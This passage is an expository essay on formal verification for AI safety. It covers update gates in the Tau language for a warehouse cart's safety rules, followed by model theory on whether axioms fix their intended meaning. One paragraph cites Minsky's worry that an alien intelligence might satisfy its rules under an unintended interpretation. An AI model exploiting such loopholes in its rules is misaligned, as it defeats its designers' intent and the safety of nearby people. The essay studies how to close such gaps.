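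The sequence of stages can't pass through all of those formulas because each stage implies the previous one. The formula can therefore change at most 2^(k·2ⁿ) times, which is 16 times for two variables and 65,536 times for four. Every stage also requires an elimination, and Asor states a triply exponential upper bound for the whole decision, one exponential above the worst case for synthesis from linear temporal logic. The example, however, settled after one stage.

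### Checking an update

Let u(n) be the update that arrives at step n, r(n) the rules in force, and s the safety condition {G(near → slow)}. The designers can write the gate as follows:

- If u(n) ≤ s and u(n) ≠ 0, then r(n) = u(n).
- Otherwise, r(n) = r(n−1).

Every update leads to exactly one value of r(n), so the gate can always continue. If the first set of rules is consistent and implies s, then every later set is also consistent and implies s. The gate accepts G slow but rejects G(near → (slow ∨ loaded)), because a loaded cart could obey that rule and still speed past a person.

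The condition u(n) ≠ 0 is necessary because a contradictory update implies every safety condition. In linear temporal logic, even this condition is too weak. For example, the rules G(near → slow) and GF ¬slow are consistent together, but no controller can guarantee both. Guarded Successor avoids this problem. According to IDNI's *tau-lang*, the documentation of the Tau language, a specification used as an element of the algebra stands for the set of all programs that satisfy it. An update is therefore nonzero only if some program can satisfy it for every input.

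A gate that rejects updates may turn away useful changes because of one bad clause. Tau Net, the company's news channel, presents "pointwise revision" as a practical way to make changes, alongside NSO and Guarded Successor. A tutorial site run by Tau users gives the formula in Formal Philosophy's *Safe infinite-recursive tables in Tau Language* (2026). To replace the old rules r with a new rule a only where a condition g holds, the program adopts

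(g ∩ a) ∪ (g′ ∩ r).

If g is "the cart is in aisle 3", the new rule a applies in aisle 3 and the old rules r apply everywhere else. When a and r both imply s, the combination does too. The combination can be contradictory even if a and r are each consistent. For example, if a requires the cart to be outside aisle 3 and r requires it to be inside, the combination permits nothing, so the gate has to test the result again.

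These guarantees last only as long as the gate stays in place. If an update could replace the whole program, the new program could obey s but accept every later update. The designers could strengthen the condition to "obey s, and reject any update that doesn't imply s". But an update meeting that condition could still accept a successor that obeys s and has no gate. Strengthening the condition again in the same way protects only one more generation. A condition covering all generations would have to refer to itself, and no finite sentence can contain itself in brackets. Logicians usually solve this problem with the kind of construction used in Tarski's proof, but that requires access to syntax, which NSO lacks. It is safer to let updates change r but never the gate.

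### Whether safe AI needs such a language

Asor calls these results "crucial necessary ingredients in any meaningful design of safe AI", arguing that a robot that takes commands in its own programming language must check whether each command is consistent with its safety conditions. According to Asor, it can do this only if the language is a temporal logic that accepts its own sentences as inputs and includes the theory of Boolean algebras.

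This is too strong, because a checker can be written in a different language from the rules it checks. A program in any ordinary programming language can decide whether G slow implies G(near → slow), and Cedar's solver already does the same kind of check for access policies. Proof-carrying code needs neither a decidable language nor a language that refers to itself. Companies are working on that approach too. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London start-up whose AI tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

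Using one language lets the designers apply the same decision procedure to the gate, because the gate is itself a specification with a variable for the update. They can then establish in advance that the gate has a valid response to every possible sequence of updates. With an external checker, they would have to prove that separately.

The check that an update implies s covers all inputs for an unlimited time, but it guarantees only s. IDNI's *Formal policy-semantics cage for HTTP 402 agentic payments (x402 + MPP)*, which documents a tool for vetting payments by AI agents, warns that no such check catches a limit set at $10,000 that should have been $1,000.

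Giving up syntax also rules out many reasonable conditions on updates. The language can't express "the update has at most a hundred lines", "the update doesn't mention the brake controller" or "a person can read the update", because a short rule and an equivalent rule written to confuse its readers are the same element. The language also can't refer to who wrote the update unless another input supplies that information. An ordinary program can easily check such facts about the text, so designers would probably want to run one before the logical gate.

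Adding some of these conditions to the language could make it undecidable. For example, the rules that designers can express using only the brake vocabulary form a subalgebra, because combining them with "and", "or" and "not" produces more rules of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the theory of Boolean algebras with a predicate for a subalgebra is undecidable. Adding such a predicate therefore can't provide a general procedure for deciding rules about "updates that concern only the brakes". The theory stays decidable with a predicate for an ideal, which is a set that contains 0, the "or" of any two of its members, and everything stronger than a member.

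### What Tau runs

IDNI released an alpha version of Tau in November 2024, according to Yatich, in *Tau Language Alpha Ushers in a New Era of Logical AI*. A user writes a specification, and Tau can check whether it is satisfiable, eliminate its quantifiers, or run it by choosing one program that satisfies it. The inputs and outputs can be Tau sentences. For example,

o1[t] & i1[t] = 0

requires each output sentence to contradict the current input sentence. IDNI lists slow simplification of some Boolean equations among the known problems.

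Tau's grammar also restricts the temporal operators "always" and "sometimes" to formulas about a fixed number of neighbouring steps, and neither operator can appear inside the other. A rule that the cart must keep returning to bay a, GF Cart(a), therefore has no direct translation.

By April 2026 Tau could also handle fixed-length binary numbers. Formal Philosophy's *Tau Language (invariants first, then execution)* (2026) includes working specifications of a turnstile with an alarm and of a card counter's running score. Other software still has to interpret raw data and pass the result to Tau. The card counter, for instance, receives +1, 0 or −1 instead of a card.

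Software for running rules that revise other rules is at an earlier stage. The tutorial on tables describes an unofficial prototype, dated May 2026, that performs pointwise revision on a four-cell algebra. It deliberately leaves out full NSO and full Guarded Successor. On one computer, Tau took about 55 seconds to confirm that fifteen test tables and formulas agreed with their expanded versions. Version 0.4.0 of IDNI's payment tool uses Tau to find conflicts among some kinds of rules and the solver Z3 for rules that involve arithmetic over time. Specifications that reason about other specifications are still on the tool's roadmap.

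IDNI also holds a US patent on the method, number 12,254,082, which lists Asor as the inventor. The terms of Asor's paper allow free personal, educational and academic use, but not creating open-source software for distribution to others. The payment tool's terms are more generous and include a royalty-free patent licence for open-source implementations that conform to its specification. Under the paper's terms alone, a research group wanting to publish its own update checker based on Guarded Successor would need IDNI's permission.

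## Testing whether the axioms fix the domain

The elimination rule behind Guarded Successor uses only the laws of atomless Boolean algebras, so it gives the same answers whether the elements are rules for a cart, sets of numbers or anything else that obeys those laws. The same is true of the decision procedures for whole and real numbers, which work for any structure that satisfies the relevant axioms. A program can settle every sentence in these theories, but each theory is also true in structures that its users don't have in mind. To test whether axioms fix the form of the domain, logicians look for a structure that satisfies the axioms but isn't isomorphic to the intended one. Such a structure always exists if the axioms are first-order and the intended domain is infinite.

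### Adding an unintended element

The main tool is the compactness theorem. If every finite subset of a possibly infinite set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then some structure makes the whole set true.

This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem. If no structure satisfied the whole set of sentences, there would be a proof of a contradiction from it. A proof has finitely many lines, so it would use only finitely many of the sentences, and no structure could satisfy all of those.

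*Lecture Notes* (2025), written for a course in model theory, uses the compactness theorem to add a number to the whole numbers. The construction starts with every sentence that is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, then adds a new constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, continuing forever. Any finite selection of these axioms excludes only finitely many values, so it is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By compactness, some structure satisfies the entire list, and there c names something that isn't an ordinary number. It must be larger than all of them, because the list includes "nothing lies between 5 and 6" and the same sentence for every other pair of neighbours. If the designers then delete the symbol c from the language, the element stays in the domain. They also can't exclude it by adding a true axiom in the original language, because the list already contained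 every such axiom.

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems extend this to the size of the domain. nLab's *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* traces them to papers by Leopold Löwenheim in 1915 and Thoralf Skolem in 1920. Suppose a theory has an infinite structure and a countable language, meaning one whose symbols can be listed one by one. For any set we choose, the upward theorem provides a structure of the theory at least as large as that set. The proof adds a new constant for each member of the set, with axioms requiring the constants to name different objects. Any finite selection of these axioms mentions only finitely many constants, which can all name different objects in the infinite structure.

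The downward theorem provides a countable structure inside the original one that satisfies exactly the same sentences. The construction starts with countably many elements. Whenever a formula "there is a y such that …" is true of elements already chosen, the next round adds one such y. There are only countably many formulas, so each round adds countably many elements. After infinitely many rounds, the chosen elements form the required structure.

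Together, the theorems show that the theory has a structure of every infinite size. Structures of different sizes can't be isomorphic, so no first-order theory with an infinite structure is categorical. The bay axioms are categorical only because they limit the domain to two objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski was the first to prove the upward theorem, and Skolem rejected it because he didn't believe in uncountable sets.

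Switching to set theory, as Tegmark and Omohundro do for their safety proofs, doesn't avoid the problem. Set theory proves that uncountable sets exist, but if it is consistent, some countable structure satisfies its axioms. This is known as Skolem's paradox. *Lecture Notes* resolves it by explaining that a set is uncountable in a structure when the structure contains no list of the set's members, though such a list can exist outside the structure.

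### Whole numbers after all the ordinary ones

Compactness shows that an unintended structure exists without describing it. For Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition and order, Zapryagaev (2019), in *Interpretations of Linear Orderings in Presburger Arithmetic*, gives one explicitly. Its elements are pairs (q, z), where q is a rational number that is at least 0 and z is an integer. If q = 0, then z must be at least 0 too. Addition works on each part separately:

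(q, z) + (r, w) = (q + r, z + w).

Pairs are ordered by their first parts, and by their second parts if the first are equal. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on behave exactly like the ordinary numbers, so (0, 1) plays the role of 1. The pair (1, 0) is larger than all of them, and any number larger than all of them is called unlimited.

We can check that the pairs satisfy Presburger arithmetic using the axioms that Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, list:

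- Addition obeys the usual laws, including cancellation.
- No number plus 1 equals 0.
- Every number except 0 is one more than some number.
- Given any two numbers, we can get from one of them to the other by adding something.
- For each prime p, every number leaves a remainder from 0 to p − 1 when divided by p.

Only the last axiom takes work to check. Dividing (½, 7) by 3, for example, gives (⅙, 2) with remainder 1, because three times (⅙, 2) is (½, 6). In general, the remainder comes from dividing z, and q can be divided exactly because it is rational. If q had to be a whole number, the construction would fail, since (1, 0) would be neither even nor odd.

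Presburger arithmetic is complete, so the pairs satisfy exactly the same sentences as the ordinary numbers, but they are ordered differently. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes a copy of the integers for each positive rational q, and between any two copies there is another. Counting down from (1, 0) gives (1, −1), (1, −2), (1, −3) and so on, and never reaches an ordinary number.

Now let the numbers count steps, and let Out(t) mean that the cart is out of bay a at step t. The designers want the cart to leave the bay for good by some deadline:

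∃d ∀t (t ≥ d → Out(t)).

In the pairs, this can be true with d = (1, 0) while the cart is still in the bay at steps 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary step. The time left shrinks by one at each step but never reaches 0 at any of these steps. Requiring Out to obey induction doesn't exclude this case. Induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of x, also holds of x + 1. Here Out(t) means the same as t ≥ d, and the pairs already satisfy induction for every formula about addition and order.

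Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, warned that an intelligence "too large, or too alien" might find a consistent interpretation of its rules that nobody intended. Suber, in *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem*, thinks Minsky had that theorem in mind. A cart that never leaves the bay breaks the deadline rule as its designers mean it, but obeys the rule if steps can be unlimited numbers. The theorem proves that this reading is consistent, but gives no reason to expect that a machine would adopt it.

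A program can add and compare the pairs much as it would ordinary numbers. (Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no unintended structure for the usual axioms of addition and multiplication has this property.) Block (2026), in *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models*, shows how to build other unintended structures for Presburger arithmetic by adding an unlimited number X with any pattern of remainders that ordinary arithmetic doesn't rule out. For each prime, we can choose whether it divides X. If these choices record which computer programs halt, no program can compute with the resulting structure. There are uncountably many ways to make the choices, but a countable structure contains only countably many numbers to realise them. Presburger arithmetic therefore has uncountably many countable structures, no two of them isomorphic.

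### Real numbers without π, or with infinitesimals

Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers gives correct answers in every real closed field. A real closed field is an ordered field in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real closed fields are exactly the structures that satisfy the same sentences as the reals.

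The smallest one consists of the real algebraic numbers, the real roots of nonzero polynomials with integer coefficients. *Positive representations over real closed fields* (2026) describes it as the real closure of the rationals, formed by adding only the roots that the axioms require. It contains √2, a root of x² − 2, but not π. A wheel one metre across rolls π metres in a full turn, so a line made of these numbers has no point where the wheel has turned exactly once, and no sentence in Tarski's language can express that this point is missing.

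Other real closed fields contain more than the reals. *Complex numbers* (2026) gives the example of Puiseux series, which are sums such as

3 + 2t^(1/2) − t + …

with real coefficients and increasing fractional exponents that share a common denominator. To find out which of two series is larger, subtract one from the other and look at the sign of the term with the lowest exponent. The difference 0.001 − t starts with 0.001, so t is less than 0.001. In the same way, t is less than every other positive real number, although it is greater than 0. Such a number is an infinitesimal, and 1/t is larger than every whole number. The fractional exponents are needed because t is positive and must have a square root.

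Suppose a rule requires the cart to keep a positive distance from people. In this field, a distance of t metres is enough.

Specifying the size of the domain wouldn't single out the reals. *Infinitesimals inside the Familiar Field of Complex Numbers* (2026) lists several real closed fields with as many elements as the reals. Some, like the Puiseux series, contain infinitesimals. Another has none but isn't isomorphic to the reals, because it leaves out a chosen real number. Michael Morley proved in 1965 that if a complete theory in a countable language has just one structure of some uncountable size, up to isomorphism, then it has just one of every uncountable size. These examples therefore show that the theory of the real field has non-isomorphic structures of every uncountable size. The same is true of Presburger arithmetic, because letting q in the pairs range over the reals gives a different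 structure from letting it range over the Puiseux series.

### Atomless algebras, a mixed case

Atomless Boolean algebras come closer to having a fixed form. All the countable ones with more than one element are isomorphic, as noted in the discussion of Guarded Successor. *Embeddings into the countable atomless Boolean algebra* (Vermeeren, 2010) gives a concrete example made of periodic sets of whole numbers, which are sets whose pattern repeats after some fixed distance, such as the even numbers. The algebra has no atoms, because doubling the length of the pattern always leaves room for a smaller nonempty set. The even numbers contain the multiples of 4, which contain the multiples of 8, and so on.

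Any two countable atomless algebras can be shown to be isomorphic by listing the elements of both and matching them one at a time. At every stage, the elements matched so far cut each algebra into finitely many pieces, and the pieces correspond. The next unmatched element x from one list covers each piece completely, partly or not at all. Its partner in the other algebra must cover the corresponding pieces in the same way, and such a partner always exists because every piece can be split. Taking x from the two lists alternately leaves no element unmatched.

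If the vocabulary is infinite, the rules of temporal logic form a countable atomless Boolean algebra. The periodic sets form one too, and any two such algebras are isomorphic. Some isomorphism between them pairs the slow-down rule with the set of even numbers.

The argument fails for uncountable algebras because their elements can't be listed one by one. *A non-spatial frame of smashing ideals* (2026) shows that the free Boolean algebra on any infinite number of generators is atomless. The generators, of which there may be uncountably many, act as independent yes-or-no propositions, and swapping any two of them gives an automorphism of the algebra. But *Rigid models of Presburger arithmetic* (2018) states the known result that, for every uncountable size, there is a Boolean algebra of that size whose only automorphism leaves every element in place. Such an algebra has at most one atom, since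 swapping two atoms would give another automorphism. Removing that atom, if there is one, leaves an atomless algebra that is also rigid, so it can't be isomorphic to the free one.

This is a good result for Guarded Successor, because its rules form a countable domain, so the domain's structure is fixed. But the designers have to state in English that the domain is countable, because no first-order axioms can require it, by the upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem.

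The table compares these theories with the bay axioms and the language of distances along an aisle. It counts structures up to isomorphism.

| Theory | Intended structure | Unintended structure with the same true sentences | Countable structures | Structures of each uncountable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay axioms with Cart(a) and Other(b) added | Two occupied bays | None of a different form | One | None |
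| Distances with 0, 1, + and ≤ | The real line | The rational line | Uncountably many | More than one |
| Presburger arithmetic | 0, 1, 2, … | The pairs (q, z) | Uncountably many | More than one |
| Ordered field of the reals | The real numbers | Real algebraic numbers; Puiseux series | Uncountably many | More than one |
| Atomless Boolean algebras with more than one element | The algebra of rules | The free algebra on uncountably many generators | One | More than one |

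### Whether the difference can affect a rule

There is a strong case for ignoring whether the axioms fix the domain. Two structures that agree on every sentence also agree on every rule that anyone can write in the language, so it seems not to matter which of them the designers have in mind.

This is right for sentences about pure quantities. Take "at every speed up to 2, a cart with a = 1 can stop within 2 metres", which reduces to

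∀v (0 ≤ v ≤ 2 → v² ≤ 4).

A first-order sentence that is true of the real numbers is also true of the real algebraic numbers and the Puiseux series. If a program confirms the sentence, the designers have learned what they wanted to know. Mathematicians use this agreement to prove a sentence in whichever real closed field is most convenient and then transfer it to the others. *Semisimple algebraic groups over real closed fields* (2026) describes this transfer as a major tool in the subject.

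But the cart's rules also contain symbols such as Near and Out, and two structures that satisfy the same sentences about numbers may differ in which further relations and operations can be defined on them. Suppose the designers later need multiplication to count crates stacked in rows and columns. Multiplication with its usual laws is possible on the ordinary numbers but not on the pairs. Let x be (1, 0). Since x is larger than every ordinary number n, the product x · x would have to be at least n times x, which is (n, 0), for every n. No pair is that large, because no rational number is larger than every whole number.

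*The additive structure of models of arithmetic* (Lipshitz and Nadel, 1978) shows which unintended structures for Presburger arithmetic also allow a multiplication that obeys the standard axioms of arithmetic. They must be "recursively saturated", which roughly means that if a program can list some conditions on a number, and for any finite selection of them some number in the structure meets that selection, then some number in the structure meets them all. The pairs fail this test for the conditions "larger than x", "larger than 2x", "larger than 3x" and so on. Every countable structure that passes it allows such a multiplication, so the new symbol excludes the pairs but not all the other unintended structures.

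New symbols can also hide a conflict between rules. Let Waiting(t) mean that the cart is waiting at step t, and suppose three people each contribute a rule:

- ¬Waiting(0) (the cart isn't waiting at the start)
- ∀t (Waiting(t + 1) → Waiting(t)) (if it is waiting at some step, it was already waiting at the step before)
- ∃t Waiting(t) (it waits at some step)

No actual run can satisfy all three rules. For example, if the cart waits at step 5, it also waited at steps 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which the first rule forbids. But no contradiction follows from the rules and the axioms of Presburger arithmetic, because all of them are true in the pairs if Waiting holds at exactly the unlimited steps.

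Unintended structures therefore affect only some of a checker's answers. If the checker proves that a rule follows from the axioms, the rule holds in every structure that satisfies them, including the intended one. But when it finds that several rules are consistent with the axioms, those rules may all be true together only in unintended structures. This is a problem for designers who chose a decidable language to find out whether their rules are compatible.

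We could detect this conflict by requiring Waiting to obey induction, but adding axioms in this way can't detect every conflict. Halpern's theorem about Presburger arithmetic with a free predicate implies that no program can list all the sentences that are true over the ordinary numbers whatever the predicate stands for. Any axioms that a program can list therefore fail to prove some of these sentences. The negation of an unproved sentence is a rule that is consistent with the axioms but that no ordinary run can satisfy.

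Linear temporal logic avoids the problem because its definition fixes the steps of a run as 0, 1, 2 and so on. A satisfiability checker for that logic will report a conflict between ¬waiting, G(X waiting → waiting) and F waiting. The restriction to ordinary steps comes from the mathematicians who defined runs this way and programmed the checker to match, not from any first-order axiom.

### Words that a first-order language cannot express

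The objection also assumes that the designers can write down what they mean. "Eventually" normally means "after some ordinary number of steps", but no formula of Presburger arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary numbers among the pairs. If Ord(x) were such a formula, the pairs would satisfy the sentence "Ord holds of 0, and of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, but not of every number". The ordinary numbers would then have to satisfy this sentence too, which is impossible by induction.

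A first-order sentence also can't express that the domain is finite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* gives the standard proof. Suppose a sentence F were true in exactly the structures with finite domains, and F were combined with "there is at least one object", "there are at least two objects" and so on. Any finite selection of these sentences would be true in a large enough finite structure, so by compactness some structure would satisfy them all. Its domain would have to be both finite and infinite, which is impossible.

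A rule about a warehouse map can easily depend on such a word. The designers have a relation Next(x, y), meaning that a corridor joins places x and y, and they want every place to be reachable from every other. *Lecture Notes* proves that no first-order theory is true of exactly the maps with this property. Suppose there were such a theory. Add constants m and n for two places, with axioms stating that m and n are different, that no corridor joins them, that no route of two corridors joins them, and so on for every length. A long enough chain of corridors with m and n at its ends satisfies the theory and any finite set of these axioms. By compactness, some map satisfies the theory and all the axioms together. The theory would guarantee a route from m to n, but the axioms rule out routes of every length.

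As Coulter argues, the language of the real field can't code a list of machine states, so it can't express how long a computation takes.

Designers can often avoid these problems by stating a limit. "Every place is at most 40 corridors from every other" can be written as a first-order sentence, though a long one. If the deadline rule requires d ≤ 100, then d is one of the numbers from 0 to 100 in every structure, because Presburger arithmetic proves that no other element is at most 100. A minimum distance of half a metre also excludes infinitesimal gaps. These limits are stricter than "eventually" and "positive", but the people who work near the cart would probably want them anyway.

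## Testing whether the axioms fix what a constant names

The bay axioms fix the number of bays but not which bay the constant *a* names. Logicians have a quick test for such gaps that uses automorphisms. If some automorphism of a structure moves an element, no formula in the language singles that element out.

The test works because an automorphism h preserves every relation and function. A basic statement such as x ≤ y is therefore true of two elements exactly when it is true of the elements h sends them to. This remains so when statements are combined with "and", "or" and "not", and when quantifiers are added, because h maps the domain onto itself. Any formula true of an element e is therefore true of h(e), so if h moves e, the formula isn't true of e alone. For example, in the integers with only the relation ≤, adding 1 to every number is an automorphism, so no formula is true of 0 alone.

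If the language already has names for some elements, the test uses only automorphisms that leave those elements in place. *Asymptotic Differential Algebra and Model Theory of Transseries* (2015) applies this version to the real numbers with 0, addition and negation. Given any finite list of named numbers, choose a positive number r that isn't a sum of rational multiples of them. Some automorphism leaves the listed numbers in place and sends r to −r, so no formula using those names is true of exactly the positive numbers. If the cart's designers leave ≤ out of their language for distances, they can't define it in that language, however many distances they name.

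An element can be undefinable even when no automorphism moves it. *Complex numbers* proves that the field of real numbers has no automorphism except the identity. An automorphism sends squares to squares, and the squares are exactly the nonnegative numbers, so it preserves order. It also leaves every rational number in place. Since the rationals below a real number determine that number, no real number can move. Yet there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many formulas, so most real numbers are undefinable.

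In some special structures, the test also works in the other direction, so each element that no automorphism moves can be singled out by a formula. *A discrete form of the theorem that each field endomorphism of R* cites Robinson's result that this holds in fields where every element is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. *A definability theorem for first order logic* proves a similar result for specially built structures in which the truth value of a sentence can be any element of a Boolean algebra.

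### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

In 1900, Alessandro Padoa described a more general method for showing that axioms don't define a symbol in terms of certain others. The method is to find two structures that satisfy the axioms, have the same domain and agree on those other symbols, but disagree on the symbol in question. If the axioms defined the symbol, the two structures would have to agree on it too. nLab's *Beth definability theorem* calls Padoa's method probably the oldest result in model theory.

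An example from ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, works well in a warehouse with one-way corridors. Suppose the cart's records show only which places are joined by a route of exactly three corridors. Can a formula work out from these records which places are joined by a route of exactly four? Take two layouts of the same eight places:

- Layout 1: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, with no corridors at places 6, 7 and 8
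- Layout 2: 1 → 3 → 6 → 4 and 2 → 7 → 8 → 5

In both layouts, the only three-corridor routes run from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5. But only layout 1 has a four-corridor route, which runs from 1 to 5. The records are identical, so no formula about them can give the right answer in both layouts.

The automorphism test is a special case of Padoa's method. Suppose an automorphism preserves everything in a structure except the constant c, and moves the element that c names. If we make c name that element's image and change nothing else, the new structure is isomorphic to the original, so it satisfies the same axioms, but c names a different element in each.

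Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa's method always works for first-order theories. If no such pair of structures exists, then some formula defines the symbol using only the other symbols. According to van Benthem's *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026), Beth reached the theorem by thinking about how Padoa's method had been used in the foundations of geometry.

The definition may be hard to find. Let Rₙ(x, y) mean that a route of exactly n corridors leads from x to y. No pair of layouts agrees on R₃ and R₄ but disagrees on R₅, so Beth's theorem guarantees a definition of R₅. Ten Cate and Comer leave it as an exercise, and one answer is

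R₅(x, y) ↔ ∃u (R₄(x, u) ∧ ∀v (R₃(v, u) → R₄(v, y))).

If there is a five-corridor route from x to y, let u be the last stop before y. Any place three corridors before u is four corridors before y, so the right side is true. Conversely, suppose some u makes the right side true, and let v be the first stop after x on the four-corridor route from x to u. Then v is three corridors before u, so it is four corridors before y, and x is five corridors before y.

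ten Cate and Comer derive Beth's theorem from a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. Craig showed that if a formula A implies a formula B, then there is a formula C, containing only symbols that A and B share, such that A implies C and C implies B. Now suppose that axioms T(R) fix a relation R in terms of the other symbols. Write a second copy of the axioms, T(R′), with a new symbol R′ in place of R. Because the axioms fix the relation, T(R) and R(x) together imply "if T(R′), then R′(x)". By compactness, finitely many axioms are enough, so Craig's theorem provides a formula C(x) between the two sides that contains neither R nor R′. The axioms T(R) therefore prove that R(x) implies C(x). The axioms T(R′) prove that C(x) implies R′(x), and renaming R′ as R gives the other half of the definition.

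Suppose the first-order axioms ensure that any two structures with the same distances and speeds also match on who is near. Then, by Beth's theorem, some formula about distances and speeds defines the designers' word "near", even if nobody has written it down. Van Benthem compares the theorem's condition to what philosophers call supervenience, as when they hold that a person's mental state can't differ without some physical difference.

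Beth's theorem can fail if we consider only finite structures. Ten Cate and Comer describe finite trees in which every branching point has two children and all the leaves are equally deep. If the points have an order, a formula can describe a branch that alternates between first and second children, and the last step shows whether the depth is odd or even. The result is the same whichever order is used, but without an order no formula can express whether the depth is odd or even. So the designers of a finite warehouse might find neither a pair of structures nor a definition.

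### Turning left or right in the complex field

Padoa's method can expose a gap even in a complete, decidable theory. Suppose the designers store the cart's heading as a complex number, with 1 for east, and multiply it by i to make a quarter turn. Their axioms describe a field that contains the rational numbers and has a root for every polynomial of positive degree. They add a constant i with the axiom i² = −1.

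A program can decide whether any given sentence in this language is true. It first eliminates the quantifiers, which leaves only equations between polynomials in i with integer coefficients. It then replaces i² with −1, which reduces each equation to r + si = 0, where r and s are integers. Such an equation is true exactly when r and s are both 0.

Conjugation, which sends r + si to r − si for all real r and s, is an automorphism of the complex field. For example, (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i, and (2 − i)(3 − i) = 5 − 5i. Every true sentence therefore stays true if the constant i names the other square root of −1. On a map where 1 stands for east, multiplying by i is a left turn if i stands for north and a right turn if it stands for south. If a cart's route planner uses one convention and its steering program uses the other, both satisfy all the axioms, but the cart turns into the wrong aisle.

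Avigad distinguishes two ways of introducing a constant. If a theory proves that exactly one object satisfies a formula, a constant for that object is only an abbreviation, and we can rewrite any sentence without it. If the theory proves only that at least one object does, a new constant still adds no theorems in the old language, but its axiom doesn't settle which object it names. The constant i is of the second kind. *What i and -i could not be* discusses the problem this poses for the view that numbers are merely places in a structure, since a complete structural description of i also fits −i.

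Other complex numbers are just as hard to single out. *Complex numbers* uses the axiom of choice to construct an automorphism that sends √2 to −√2. Formulas without the constant i single out only the rational numbers. If the designers add a predicate for the real numbers, they can define √2 as the number that squares to 2 and is itself the square of a real number. That predicate doesn't help with i, because conjugation leaves every real number in place.

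### Two metres in Tarski's geometry

Tarski's axioms for plane geometry use only two relations between points. B(p, m, q) means that m lies between p and q, and D(p, q, u, v) means that p and q are as far apart as u and v. One of the axioms, listed in *First-Order Axiom Systems ℰd and ℰda Extending Tarski's ℰ₂* (2025), is that any segment can be extended by the length of any other. Tarski proved that the theory is complete and decidable.

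Doubling every point's distance from some fixed point is an automorphism because it preserves betweenness and keeps equal distances equal. It maps points two metres apart to points four metres apart, so no formula is true of exactly the pairs that are two metres apart. Formulas can still compare lengths, as in "the gap to the wall is at least twice the length of the cart".

To state a distance in metres, the designers have to name two points, u and v, and treat the distance between them as one metre. "The points p and q are two metres apart" then becomes

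∃m (B(p, m, q) ∧ D(p, m, u, v) ∧ D(m, q, u, v)).

*Bridging Classical and Modern Approaches to Thales' Theorem* (2025) notes that the choice of a unit segment is a convention. The axioms can require only that u and v are different points, because shifting, turning and rescaling the plane can carry any two different points to any other two. If u and v are a millimetre apart, a cart that stops two millimetres from a person obeys a rule to stop two "metres" away.

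Adding a distance function d doesn't solve this problem. If d satisfies the usual laws of Euclidean distance, so does the function that doubles every value of d. Both functions give the same betweenness relation and the same equalities between distances, so they are the kind of pair that Padoa's method requires.

### Rules in an atomless algebra

For any two elements of the countable atomless Boolean algebra other than 0 and 1, some automorphism moves the first to the second. Jeřábek explains that such an element u splits every x into a part inside u, x ∩ u, and a part outside it, x ∩ u′, and that we can choose the two parts independently. The elements inside u form a countable atomless algebra, and so do those outside it.

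Take another element w and split the algebra in the same way. All countable atomless algebras with more than one element are isomorphic, so we can match the part inside u with the part inside w, and the part outside u with the part outside w. Together, these two isomorphisms form an automorphism that sends u to w.

The elements can be rules for the cart, and u can be the slow-down rule G(near → slow). Its negation, F(near ∧ ¬slow), requires the cart to go fast near a person at some moment. Some automorphism swaps the rule and its negation. Suppose the designers add a constant s for their safety condition, with the axioms s ≠ 0 and s ≠ 1. The resulting theory is complete and decidable, but s could name the slow-down rule, its negation or any other rule that some runs obey and others violate.

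Asor's uninterpreted constants behave this way, but the definition of the language fixes what a constant names if it quotes a sentence in curly brackets. For example, {G(near → slow)} names the slow-down rule. Every element of the algebra has such a constant, so only the identity automorphism leaves all the named elements in place.

The designers should therefore quote their safety condition instead of describing it with a few axioms. A partial description such as s ≤ {G(near → slow)} guarantees that any update implying s also implies the slow-down rule. But it doesn't determine which updates the gate should accept, since s could be G slow or a much stricter rule that excludes nearly everything.

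### A constant for π

To work out how far a wheel one metre across rolls, the designers might add a constant c for π to the theory of the real field. They can describe it with infinitely many axioms:

3 < c < 4, 3.1 < c < 3.2, 3.14 < c < 3.15, …

π is the only real number that satisfies all the axioms. The resulting theory is also complete and decidable. Eliminating quantifiers reduces each sentence to comparisons between polynomials in c with integer coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial of this kind, so computing enough digits of π always settles whether such a polynomial is positive or negative at π.

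The same fact shows that no single formula without c defines π. Once its quantifiers are eliminated, such a formula only compares polynomials in x with 0. Any of these polynomials that is 0 at π is 0 everywhere, so each has the same sign at π as at all numbers close enough to π. A formula true of π is therefore also true of those numbers. For example, "x² < 10 and 7x < 22" is true of both π and 3.14. Likewise, any finite set of the axioms for c is true of some rational number.

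Even the infinite list doesn't fix c in every structure. The Puiseux series, which satisfy the same sentences as the real numbers, contain the infinitesimal t. Adding t to π doesn't take it past any rational number, so π + t satisfies every axiom for c. This gives two structures with the same domain and field operations that differ only in whether c names π or π + t. Padoa's method thus shows that the axioms don't fix c, which the automorphism test can't show in the field of real numbers because the only automorphism of that field is the identity.

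This gap matters less to the designers than the other gaps do. The single axiom 3.14159 < c < 3.14160 limits the error to a hundredth of a millimetre per turn of the wheel, while a mistake about i sends the cart the wrong way.

They can also use the real numbers to state an order without a new symbol. In the real field, the usual axioms for an ordered field fix the relation <, so Beth's theorem guarantees a definition in terms of addition and multiplication. *Three classical theorems* gives it as

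a < b ↔ ∃z (z ≠ 0 ∧ a + z² = b).

The corresponding question for addition alone had the opposite answer, because multiplication is what makes squares available.

### Which bay has the charger

While both bays are empty, swapping them is an automorphism, so the relations Cart and Other can't single out the bay the designers mean by a.

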